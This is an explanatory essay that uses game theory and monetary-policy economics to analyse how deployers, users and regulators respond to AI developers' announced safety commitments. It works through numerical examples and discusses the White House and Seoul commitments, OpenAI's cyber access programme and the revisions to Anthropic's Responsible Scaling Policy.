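# How users, deployers and regulators respond when an AI developer announces future safety commitments

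## What an announced safety commitment is and who has to respond to it

An announced safety commitment is a public promise by an AI developer (a company that trains general-purpose AI models) to take a stated safety measure later. The measure might be an identity check on customers, a security upgrade, or a refusal to release a model above some level of danger. Many of these commitments appear in safety frameworks, documents that set out a developer's risk thresholds and the measures tied to them. Others appear in product notices or joint declarations at summits.

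People act on such statements long before the measure takes effect. A deployer, meaning a business or public body that builds the developer's model into its own product or service, may start work on new safeguards or postpone it. A user may sign up or hold back. A regulator may draft a rule or decide that it can wait. Each has to guess what the developer will do and, to some extent, what the others will do, which is usually harder. There is little direct research on how they respond. Economists have studied announcements of future policy for decades, and their models are the best tools available, but their theorems are about households and central banks, so any conclusions about AI companies drawn from them are only inferences.

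### Three forms of commitment

The simplest commitments specify a date. On 30 April 2026, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) that individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber who used its most cyber-capable models would have to switch on stronger account protection from 1 June. The programme gives vetted security specialists more capable and permissive models. Organisations could instead attest that their single sign-on already resisted phishing. Under a stricter requirement that followed, members without a hardware-backed passkey by 1 September would fall back to default model access, according to Mitchell (2026) in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access*. Yubico (2026) announced on 1 September that the requirement had taken effect, but Yubico sells the keys, so it is hardly a neutral source, and the commitment was an easy one to keep.

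An if-then commitment takes effect when a stated condition is met, whenever that happens. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic commits to extending protections at least as strong as its present ones to a wider set of uses if it determines that its models could significantly help expert-backed teams make chemical or biological weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic judges whether the condition has been met, so an outsider has to guess both when the capability will arrive and whether Anthropic will say so. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by one of the people who developed if-then commitments with the evaluation organisation METR in 2023, explains that even a commitment that isn't ironclad can work, because a company that has declared a model unsafe to train without certain protections will try hard to have them ready to avoid embarrassment.

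Some announced goals carry no obligation, so a target date alone is weak evidence of one. The same Roadmap lists security and safeguards projects with target dates, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes them as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". On 5 May 2026 Anthropic moved the target for the first phase of one exploratory security project from 15 May to 30 September, because it preferred to put the resources into broader security improvements. This broke no promise, but a deployer who had planned around 15 May would still have been wrong. Anthropic does have something at stake, since GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the company concedes missing its goals would "reflect poorly" on it.

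One document can contain more than one form of commitment. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made a dated commitment to publish risk thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025. They also made a far more demanding if-then commitment. FE News' *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments* records that they agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Anyone assessing the Seoul text has to assess the two commitments separately.

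### What people have to decide now

Users mostly have to decide whether to adopt a model now or wait. Someone worried about misuse may adopt sooner because a safeguard is coming. A security researcher who expects a restriction may hurry to finish work under the old terms, or move to another supplier.

Deployers face the hardest choice, because safeguards take time to build. They have to decide whether to buy identity checks, keep records of use, rewrite customer contracts and train staff before they know whether the developer will require any of this. After OpenAI's April notice, organisations had about a month to decide whether their sign-on systems were good enough.

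A regulator can legislate, inspect, or wait to see whether the developer delivers. Waiting risks regulatory pre-emption, in which voluntary action by companies can weaken or delay a law that would otherwise have passed. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the Seoul commitments but said, in a statement carried by FE News, that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. That is his opinion about what regulators should do. It is harder to establish whether the commitments actually slowed any regulators down.

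### A running example

Suppose a developer announces today that in T quarters its models will do high-risk cybersecurity work, such as probing a live network for weaknesses, only for verified customers whose use is logged. Deployers who serve such customers must decide now how much to spend on verification and logging. If they build these systems and the developer drops the plan, they have wasted much of the money. If they wait and the developer goes ahead, they lose this business until their systems are ready.

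The credibility of the commitment, p, is the probability a deployer assigns to the developer keeping it. Two deployers can read the same announcement and assign different values to p.

The example is invented but resembles a real programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI launched in February 2026. The launch notice, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), describes an "identity and trust-based framework" for putting stronger cyber capabilities in the right hands, with automated monitoring for suspicious activity. By April, OpenAI planned to extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI started with a pilot, whereas the invented developer gives T quarters' notice and leaves much of the work to deployers. The delay between the announcement and the measure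 makes today's spending risky.

### Private information and common knowledge

Unlike users, deployers and regulators, the developer knows its test results, its costs and how seriously its managers take the plan. Economists call this private information. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, found that developers often did not disclose what their models could do until deployment, and sometimes not until later. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published its system card, the document reporting its safety tests, in August. Pistillo and Stix warn that such gaps can lead regulators to regulate too much or too little.

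Deployers also lack information about each other, and here the definitions need some care. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, uses the standard ones. List the possible states of the world, and group together the states that an actor i cannot tell apart. If the true state is ω, write Πᵢ(ω) for the group that contains it. The actor knows an event A when every state in that group belongs to A:

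Kᵢ(A) = {ω : Πᵢ(ω) ⊆ A}

An event is mutual knowledge when everyone knows about it. It is common knowledge when everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows about it, and so on without end. A higher-order belief is a belief about what other people believe.

One of Liang's examples, recast for two deployers, shows how mutual knowledge can fall short of common knowledge. Of six possible states, the developer keeps its word in states 3, 4, 5 and 6. Deployer 1 cannot distinguish among states 1, 2 and 3, nor between 4 and 5. Deployer 2 cannot distinguish 1 from 2, nor 3 from 4. If the true state is 4, both deployers know that the developer will keep its word. But deployer 2 thinks the state might be 3, in which case deployer 1 would not know, so deployer 2 cannot count on deployer 1 to act. In state 5 each knows that the other knows, but deployer 1 cannot rule out state 4, where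 deployer 2 would be unsure whether deployer 1 knows. Only in state 6 is it common knowledge that the developer will keep its word, meaning that both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end.

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, proved that a break so far up the chain can affect behaviour. In the running example, his game has two deployers, each of which either builds safeguards or leaves its systems alone. The developer will drop the plan with probability 0.51 and carry it out with probability 0.49, the figures used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. Each deployer gains M if both build and the plan goes ahead, or if both leave their systems alone and the developer drops the plan. A deployer that builds alone loses L, which is larger than M. A deployer that leaves its systems alone never takes a loss.

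Deployer 1 learns whether the plan is going ahead. If it is, deployer 1's computer automatically e-mails deployer 2's, which automatically confirms receipt. The computers keep confirming each other's confirmations until a message is lost. Each message has a small chance of being lost, say 1%, so they send about a hundred messages on average. By then both deployers know that the plan is going ahead, each knows that the other knows, and so on for many levels.

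Neither of them builds. The argument starts from the case where the plan is dead and deployer 1 leaves its systems alone:

1. Suppose deployer 2 has received nothing. Either the plan is dead (0.51) or it is alive and the first e-mail went missing (0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049). The plan is dead with probability of about 99%, so deployer 2 leaves its systems alone.
2. Suppose deployer 1 has sent one e-mail and had no reply. Either its own message went missing (0.01) or the reply did (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The first case is slightly likelier, at about 50.25%, and in that case deployer 2 is sitting still for the reason just given. Building would bring at most 0.4975M − 0.5025L, which is negative because L exceeds M. Deployer 1 leaves its systems alone too.
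3. Deployer 2, having received one e-mail and heard nothing after its reply, now faces the same odds as deployer 1 did, and so on up the chain, however many messages have passed.

If the plan had been common knowledge, both could have built and gained M. *Faulty Communication* extends the result to more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. This seems much like an industry whose companies talk at separate conferences and in separate trade bodies.

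This is a theorem and does not describe how compliance departments behave. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020) notes that Rubinstein ran no experiment and only speculated about how people would play. Real managers do not reason through a hundred layers of confirmation. A more limited inference for AI is that a developer that posts a commitment on its website can make the wording close to common knowledge without making it common knowledge that deployers believe it. Deployers' spending depends on whether that belief is common knowledge. Economists often use a number between 0 and 1, here called λ, for how far beliefs about others' beliefs move when people's own beliefs move. At λ = 1 the news is common knowledge.

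### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose, using made-up figures, that building verification and logging now would cost a deployer $200,000, and that being unready when the restriction starts would cost it $500,000 in lost business. If the probability p that the restriction starts is 0.3, the expected loss from waiting is $150,000, so the deployer waits. If better evidence raises p to 0.5, the expected loss is $250,000, so it builds. This is the commitment's direct effect, meaning the change in behaviour it causes when everyone else's behaviour is held fixed.

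If p is 0.3 again but the deployer expects most other deployers to build, it also expects the price of building to fall to $120,000, because suppliers of identity checks can spread their costs over more customers. The deployer then builds because the price is below $150,000, although it trusts the developer no more than before. This response to what it expects others to do is the indirect effect. If every deployer is in the same position, there are two stable outcomes at the same p. Either all of them build because they expect each other to, or none do. Rubinstein's players are stuck in this kind of problem.

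Deployers' actions are strategic complements if each does more when the others do more, and strategic substitutes if each does less. For example, a small deployer might sensibly wait if it expects a large one to build a verification system and rent it out at short notice. A regulator who sees deployers building safeguards may feel less need to legislate, while deployers who expect legislation may build sooner. It helps to establish the direction of these reactions before calculating their effects, because a more widely held belief that others will act raises spending when actions are complements and lowers it when they are substitutes.

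### Forward guidance, and where the comparison is weak

The best-studied case of the same problem is forward guidance, a central bank's announcements about future interest rates. If the bank announces that rates will stay low for two years, the direct effect is that a household may borrow more today because loans will be cheap. Indirectly, the household may also spend more because it expects other people to spend more, which would raise its income and prices generally. Standard models assume that the announcement is common knowledge. *Forward Guidance without Common Knowledge* (Angeletos and Lian, 2018) showed that the indirect effects shrink without that assumption.

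Economists also distinguish Odyssean guidance, in which a central bank commits itself to a future action, from Delphic guidance, in which it only forecasts what it is likely to do. Among AI commitments, Anthropic's target dates are closer to Delphic guidance, and the Seoul promise not to deploy is closer to Odyssean guidance, at least on paper.

Central banks and AI developers share the weakness of time inconsistency, which means that a promise that is best to make now may be best to break when it falls due. The comparison is poor in other respects.

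Unlike a central bank, which has no competitor setting a rival policy rate in the same currency, an AI developer has several competitors, so a deployer who dislikes a verification rule can buy elsewhere. OpenAI expected that many cyber-capable models would soon be widely available from other providers, including open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Anthropic treats rivalry as a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it therefore declines to commit unilaterally to its own recommendations for the industry.

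A developer also lacks the kind of legal mandate that a central bank has. Anthropic calls its policy a "voluntary framework", and its changelog lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing its revisions, but a deployer planning a year ahead has to allow for another one.

The developer also has a commercial interest, since it sells the access that it promises to restrict. In the running example, a strict rule loses the developer customers on the day it takes effect, whereas the announcement may win it goodwill at once. Outsiders can see an interest rate as soon as the bank sets it, but they cannot easily see whether a deployer's logs are complete or whether the developer turned anyone away. Forward guidance is a fair guide to how AI commitments work, but because of these differences, the measured size of its effects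 is not a fair guide to the size of theirs.

### The order of work

A developer drafting a commitment, a deployer deciding how far to rely on one and a regulator deciding whether to wait can all follow the same two steps. The first is to judge the promise, because every later calculation needs a value of p. The second is to calculate the response using p, the delay T and a view of how much each actor's choice depends on the others'.

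That calculation treats deployers as roughly alike, but a bank with a security department and a two-person start-up will react differently, and a regulator is not choosing a budget at all. The next step is therefore to check each group separately, and the one after that is to identify who gains if the commitment fails. In the running example, these include a rival developer willing to serve unverified customers and any large customer with enough leverage to demand an exemption.

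The announcement is worth drafting only after any weaknesses have been identified, because its wording has to address them. Measuring the result comes last, but someone has to record what deployers are spending on verification and logging before the announcement so that later figures can be compared with it.

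## Judging whether the promise will be kept

The deployer in the running example should build when p, the credibility of the promise, is above 0.4, because building costs $200,000 and being unready costs $500,000. It needs only enough evidence to be fairly sure whether p is above 0.4. That evidence comes from the wording of the promise, the developer's incentives on the day the promise falls due, and its record with earlier promises. AI developers have a short record, and much of it is hard for outsiders to check.

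### Reading the text

The first step is to establish what the developer has promised to do. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Nobody could prove that a company had broken this commitment, because it doesn't specify what a team needs to count as empowered. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had to divide the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions before they could score the companies. Even then, two scorers working independently disagreed on about a quarter of the answers.

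The scope of a commitment can matter as much as its vagueness. The White House commitments of July 2023 covered only models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4. The version that eight more companies signed that September covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one. The September wording could therefore cover a new model from a company well behind the leaders even if the July wording did not.

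A deployer can next check whether the commitment has a date and, if it does, plan backwards from it. An if-then commitment has a condition instead, and the deployer needs to know who decides whether it is met. Under the April 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic treats its threshold for automated AI research as met if it determines that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically for reasons likely to involve automation. An outsider can't observe the first condition and would struggle to establish what caused the speed-up in the second.

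The text should also state who may revise the promise, and how quickly. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect. This procedure stops a manager from quietly deleting an inconvenient line, but a deployer might learn of a change only on the day it happens. A deployer who needs six months to build safeguards would benefit more from a guaranteed notice period than from another required approval.

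Finally, rivals' conduct may release the developer from its promise. Anthropic now states such conditions openly. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. That commitment lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the relevant competitors can make the same strong argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their level of protection. It concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether either situation applies. A deployer relying on these clauses therefore has to estimate the behaviour of several companies.

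### Whether the developer will still want to keep it

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that even a well-meaning government can make promises that it will later prefer to break. One of their examples is a flood plain. The best outcome is for nobody to build houses there, so the government announces that it won't pay for dams. But people foresee that once the houses are built, the government will prefer paying for dams to letting the houses flood, so they build anyway.

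The running example can have the same structure. Suppose, with invented figures, that the developer gains $6 million if deployers build verification systems, because misuse falls and cautious customers sign up. Enforcing the restriction costs it $2 million in lost sales. Its payoffs, in millions of dollars, are then:

| | Developer enforces the restriction | Developer drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers have built | 4 | 6 |
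| Deployers have waited | −2 | 0 |

When the time comes to enforce the restriction, the developer is $2 million better off dropping it, whatever deployers have done. Deployers who work this out will wait, and the developer will end up with nothing. It would have made $4 million if it could have committed itself irrevocably to enforcing the restriction. This problem is called time inconsistency, and it can arise even if the developer sincerely intends to keep its promise when it makes it.

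The promise becomes credible if breaking it would cost the developer more than $2 million. That cost might come from lost contracts, resignations or embarrassment, or from laws that penalise false statements about a safety framework. Pressure from rivals and large customers makes the promise less credible by raising what the developer would gain from dropping the restriction. Anyone judging the promise has to estimate both the cost and the gain for the day it falls due, when conditions may be very different from those at the announcement.

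If-then commitments probably have a worse version of this problem. The capability that triggers the safeguard is often what makes the AI model valuable, so the temptation to break the promise may be greatest just as it falls due. I infer this from the theoretical model and know of no measurement of it in AI companies. A developer that judges whether its own condition has been met can also avoid the safeguard by deciding that it hasn't. GovAI reports that one justification for Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite was that the old version gave the company a reason not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause.

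### What words alone can tell a deployer

Making an announcement takes almost no money or effort. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows when cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send, can inform a listener whose interests differ from the speaker's.

Let θ be how firmly the developer intends to enforce its restriction, from 0 for not at all to 1 for without exception. The developer knows θ. The deployer doesn't, and thinks every value equally likely. The deployer wants its level of preparation, y, to equal θ, so its loss is (y − θ)². The developer would like deployers to prepare somewhat more than its real intentions justify, so its loss is (y − θ − b)², where b measures the conflict of interest. Crawford and Sobel proved that the developer's messages can do no more than sort θ into a limited number of bands. There can be N bands only if

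2N(N − 1)b < 1

With b = 0.1, the largest possible N is 2. The boundary between the bands falls at θ = 0.3. Below it, the developer says something like "we are exploring this", and the deployer prepares at the middle of the lower band, 0.15. Above it, the developer says "we will do this", and the deployer prepares at 0.65. A developer exactly at the boundary would like preparation of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so the developer has no reason to prefer either message.

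Stronger wording doesn't make an announcement more informative. If deployers took "we solemnly commit" to mean a θ above 0.8, a developer at 0.7 would use the phrase too, because it wants deployers to prepare as if θ were 0.8 and the stronger phrase brings them closer to that. The phrase would soon mean no more than "we will". Once b reaches 0.25, no wording conveys any information about θ. Even when b is small, there is always another equilibrium in which deployers ignore every announcement.

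The theorem covers a single message to a single listener, where the sender loses nothing by sending it, so it applies only roughly to a company that will make many announcements to many audiences. It does suggest that an admission deserves more belief than a boast. When Anthropic describes its roadmap targets as goals and not hard commitments, it gives up some credit, and a reader can believe the description. When a developer calls something a firm commitment, the word "firm" shouldn't change p unless a developer that didn't mean it would lose something by saying it.

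### What a kept promise is worth

Reputation is the usual remedy for both problems. *Inflation and Reputation* (Backus and Driffill, 1985) models a public that doesn't know which of two types of government it faces. The committed type always keeps its promise of low inflation, while the other, here called the opportunist, keeps it only when that serves its interests. The public watches what happens and revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

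Let μ be the probability that a developer is the committed type, and q the probability that an opportunist would keep a particular promise. After the developer keeps it, the new probability is

μ′ = μ / (μ + (1 − μ)q)

If μ, the probability that a developer always keeps its promises, starts at 0.5, and an opportunist would keep an easy promise with probability 0.8, then one kept easy promise raises μ to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Keeping a hard promise, which an opportunist would do with probability only 0.2, raises μ from 0.5 to 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. It would take eight kept easy promises to raise μ more than that. OpenAI kept its promise to require passkeys, but that was an easy one, so a deployer learns little from it about whether OpenAI would turn away a large customer to keep a promise.

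The example treats q as fixed. In Backus and Driffill's model the opportunist chooses it, so a good record is less reassuring than it looks. Early on, an opportunist has a long future in which to benefit from being trusted, so it keeps its promises even when breaking them would help it at the time. Since both types behave alike, the public learns almost nothing about which one it is dealing with. The opportunist starts to break promises as the end approaches and it has less time left to benefit from a good reputation. Something similar might happen at an AI company whose managers think that one coming model will decide the competition, because they would have little reason to protect the company's reputation after that. This is again an inference, and a fairly speculative one.

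In the model, a single broken promise proves that the developer is an opportunist. This is too harsh for AI, because an honest developer may find that a promise has become impossible to keep or no longer makes anyone safer. If a committed developer would break a promise with probability 0.1 and an opportunist with probability 0.8, a broken promise lowers μ from 0.5 to about 0.11. That is still a severe penalty, so it matters a great deal whether the developer really broke a promise.

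### The White House and Seoul commitments

The White House commitments are the best-studied record so far. Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen signatories on 30 questions that they took word for word from the commitments. A company got a point on a question only if it had itself published enough evidence by 31 December 2024. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. When the two scorers disagreed, the whole team discussed the case and agreed on a final score.

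The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, averaged 74.4%, and the rest averaged 40.7%.

The companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the parameters that a thief would need to copy a model. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The figures differ only because the paper gives Palantir zero in one place and full marks in another. Either way, at least ten of the sixteen companies scored zero. The next lowest average was 34.4%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and half the companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues found evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with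 the government, but found none for the other companies.

The highest average, 92.2%, was for watermarking and similar ways of tracing AI-generated content, but it is inflated because many companies got the points for making no audio or image models at all. Among the eight that made such models, the average was still 83.9%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. In terms of reputation, this promise has a q close to 1, since a company that cared nothing for safety would also want to advertise what its model can do.

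A deployer shouldn't use 53% as an estimate of p. A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and most of the commitments didn't oblige companies to publish any. Some companies have good reason not to disclose details of their security. The researchers also gave a score of one for constructive steps even when the company was doing something contradictory. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

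The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than fifteen months to comply, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the first group scored higher partly because its promises were easier to keep.

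Companies' own accounts of their compliance are even weaker evidence. Meta said it had met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models, but the commitment was meant to go beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited a programme that pays people for finding security flaws, but did not say that it covered AI systems. An earlier check by *MIT Technology Review*, which Wang and colleagues summarise, relied on answers from six of the first seven signatories. It found progress on adversarial testing and watermarking, and less on sharing information and public reporting.

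The record on the Seoul commitments of May 2024 is thinner. The easy part was the dated promise to publish risk thresholds. GovAI counted twelve companies with a safety framework by March 2026, including Anthropic. Sixteen companies signed at Seoul, so more than a year after the deadline, at least four of them had no framework that GovAI counted. The number may be higher, because GovAI doesn't say that all twelve were signatories. Some of the companies that did publish had little left to do by the time of the summit. Anthropic (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within a few months of its own policy of September 2023.

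The promise to hold back a model that was too risky was the harder half to judge. Each company sets its own thresholds and measures its own risks, so outsiders have no agreed way to score it. They can roughly check the promise by comparing it with the company's current framework, though that comparison has been awkward for Anthropic, one of the signatories, since February 2026.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

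Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and required stricter security and testing at each successive level. Anthropic (2023) committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build more capable models outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures. It expected the requirements for the next level to be "difficult, binding constraints" and undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It added in a footnote that other companies' dangerous language models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous.

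In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government's call for policies of this kind, Anthropic described its commitment to pause as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the protocols it was adopting unilaterally.

Anthropic also reserved the right to revise the policy, through much the same board procedure as it uses now. It wrote in its announcement that "rapid iteration and course correction" would almost certainly be necessary. In the policy itself, Anthropic said most changes would be incremental, such as adding a level or adjusting a test. It envisaged loosening the policy substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and then only in consultation with governments.

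Version 2.0 followed in October 2024. On its opening page, Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but it widened the exception later in the document, making the promise less firm than the opening suggested. According to GovAI, Anthropic could now lower its own safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would press the US government to regulate. GovAI concludes that all of the policy's commitments were therefore conditional in principle.

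Anthropic kept some of its promises under the old policy. In May 2025 it activated its third level of safeguards, although it wasn't sure that its models had crossed the threshold. This required tighter security and filters that block dangerous content. Anthropic says the costs were reasonable, so the promise was probably neither easy nor very expensive to keep.

On 24 February 2026, with version 3.0, it dropped the pause pledge. The pledge had lasted twenty-nine months. Anthropic gave several reasons, besides the argument that a company pausing alone would let the least careful developers set the pace:

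- It had expected thresholds to be clear, and they weren't. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests, and even a large laboratory trial, couldn't establish that the risk was high.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political mood had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- The protections for later levels might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which called the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

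Anthropic says it could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It kept its existing safeguards and moved the more demanding ones into a list of recommendations for the industry. It also began publishing regular risk reports and promised to have an outside party check each year whether it follows its main procedures.

Critics called this a broken promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay published on 1 April 2026, argues that people had relied on the pledge and that breaking it made later trust and coordination harder, both with Anthropic and between companies and governments. But the essay credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to act on it. It also says that almost nobody, even among those who want Anthropic to pause, thinks it should do so merely because it once said it would. Oliver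 Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, took a similar view. He thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wanted the company held to account for having made the promise.

The essay goes further, claiming that Anthropic is now willing to reach dangerous thresholds first unless others explicitly commit to hold back. That overstates the case, since the new policy still requires a delay if Anthropic has a clear lead and can't show that the risks are contained. But this requirement applies only to extremely capable models, and Anthropic decides whether it has the lead.

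Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and a section of the document said so. That defence is less convincing as an account of what readers had been led to expect. Dropping the central commitment was not an incremental change, and Anthropic didn't claim that the emergency described in 2023 had arrived. The wider exception of 2024 gave readers better warning, but it still applied only if a competitor had passed a threshold or was about to. GovAI, which supports much of the new policy, thinks Anthropic gave the impression that the pledge was binding and failed to correct it.

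### How informed readers understood the pledge

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reproduces an exchange from before version 3.0, in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the relevant sentence in bold and told the critic that he evidently hadn't read the policy. After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger maintained that he had only been explaining what the limits were, and had not said that Anthropic would never change them. The essay and Habryka both describe this as hard to reconcile with the original exchange.

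Habryka, a well-informed outsider, says that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy would bind the company even when it was tempted to break it. He also says that Holden Karnofsky, the senior employee who later led the rewrite, consistently described a weaker commitment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, had given the policy no credence. The three therefore had quite different estimates of p for the same published document, and private conversations with staff had widened the gap.

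Hubinger predicted a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would eventually force it to pause, and Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. By April 2026 the market's estimate was about zero. Few deployers will have a market to consult, and a small market can easily be wrong, but even a rough public estimate would have revealed the disagreement early.

The episode looks like time inconsistency, since Anthropic made the pledge when a pause was remote and dropped it as the more demanding safety levels came closer. It also looks like learning, since biological risk was difficult to measure and RAND's findings were not of Anthropic's making. An outsider can't tell these explanations apart with much confidence. An opportunist could have kept the pledge on paper and declared every model to be below the threshold, which would have done less damage to its reputation, but Anthropic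 didn't do that. I would therefore lower my estimate that Anthropic is the committed type only modestly. I would lower much further my estimate that any company's distant, open-ended pledge will survive until it is needed. Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made the pledge, and staff turnover alone makes old promises less secure.

### Putting a number on p

A simple formula keeps these judgements apart:

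p = s × [μ + (1 − μ)q]

Here s is the probability that nothing happens before the due date that would make even a committed developer revise the promise. The part in brackets is the probability that the developer then keeps the promise, averaged over the two types. An opportunist's use of the revision clause is accounted for only in q, to avoid double counting.

Suppose the restriction in the running example is due in a year and the deployer sets s at 0.8, μ at 0.5 and q at 0.2. Then p is 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48, and the deployer builds. If the developer had already kept one costly promise, μ would be 0.83 and p about 0.69. If instead the restriction applied only once the developer judged its model dangerous enough, the deployer would also have to multiply by the chance that the developer admits the danger when it is real. If that chance is 0.7, p falls from 0.48 to about 0.34 and the deployer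 waits, even if the dangerous capability is certain to arrive within the year.

All these inputs are judgements, so the deployer should try several values. If it is unsure whether μ is 0.3 or 0.7, and s and q stay the same, p for the dated promise could be anywhere between 0.35 and 0.61. That range includes 0.4, so the deployer can't yet tell from the promise alone whether building is worth the money.

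## Calculating the response when people are unsure what others know

A deployer that can't decide from p alone must also consider what other deployers will do, because their spending can lower its own costs. Angeletos and Lian calculated how strongly a group responds to news of a future policy when its members doubt that the others have taken in the news. Their theorems hold for any group that fits the assumptions, but it is an inference that AI deployers do. Nobody appears to have measured the relevant quantities for AI, so all the figures for deployers below are invented.

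### How much each deployer spends

Until now the deployer in the running example has either built or waited. In this model it chooses an amount to spend each quarter. Let aᵢ(t) be deployer i's extra spending on verification and logging in quarter t, and a(t) the average across all deployers. Θ(t) is the extra spending that the restriction itself calls for in quarter t. It is zero until the restriction starts in quarter T. Each deployer's best choice is

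aᵢ(t) = Θ(t) + γEᵢ[aᵢ(t+1)] + αEᵢ[a(t+1)]

where Eᵢ means what deployer i expects, given what it knows at the time.

The number γ measures the direct effect, which is the extra amount a deployer spends now for each dollar it expects to spend next quarter. For example, a company that will need a large logging system in spring starts hiring in winter, whatever its competitors are doing. The number α measures the indirect effect, which is the extra amount a deployer spends now for each dollar it expects other deployers to spend, on average, next quarter. This effect is positive when deployers' spending decisions are strategic complements.

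The equation has no terms more than one quarter ahead. But next quarter's spending depends on the quarter after that, so news about quarter T affects spending in the quarter before it, then the one before that, and so on back to the present.

With a graded choice, there is only one stable outcome for any given set of beliefs, whereas the example had two at the same p when deployers could only build or wait. The model therefore can't represent an industry in which everyone is waiting for someone else to start, or a sudden joint move to abandon a rule. Representing either requires a different kind of game.

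### The response under common knowledge

Suppose γ is 0.5, α is 0.4, and the restriction starts in four quarters, when it will call for $100,000 of extra spending per deployer. Suppose too that all this is common knowledge. Today's spending then follows by working backwards:

1. In quarter 4 the restriction is in force, and every deployer spends the extra $100,000.
2. In quarter 3 each deployer expects to spend $100,000 next quarter and expects the others to do the same. It spends 0.5 × $100,000 plus 0.4 × $100,000, or $90,000.
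3. In quarter 2 it expects $90,000 from itself and from the others next quarter, so it spends 0.9 × $90,000, or $81,000.
4. The same step gives $72,900 in quarter 1 and $65,610 today.

Each quarter of delay multiplies the response by γ + α. For every dollar of spending that deployers expect the restriction to require at date T, they therefore spend today

(γ + α)ᵀ

The direct effect alone is γᵀ, which here is 0.0625, or $6,250. More than nine-tenths of today's $65,610 comes from deployers expecting other deployers to spend. Nobody could infer this split from the total, because the formula depends only on the sum of γ and α. The split begins to affect the total once deployers are unsure what the others know.

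### Adding doubt about the others

Now suppose each deployer that heard and believed the announcement thinks there is a 25% chance that any other deployer missed it or didn't believe it. A deployer that missed it spends nothing extra until the restriction arrives.

An informed deployer still spends $90,000 in quarter 3. Everyone will see the restriction in force in quarter 4, including those who missed the announcement, so the deployer still expects the others to spend $100,000 then.

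In quarter 2, the deployer still expects to spend $90,000 next quarter, but it expects the others to average only 75% of that, or $67,500. It therefore spends 0.5 × $90,000 plus 0.4 × $67,500, which is $72,000, instead of the $81,000 it would have spent under common knowledge. The same calculation gives $57,600 in quarter 1 and $46,080 today. Today's spending is 70% of the common-knowledge figure, although the deployer is as sure of the restriction as it was before.

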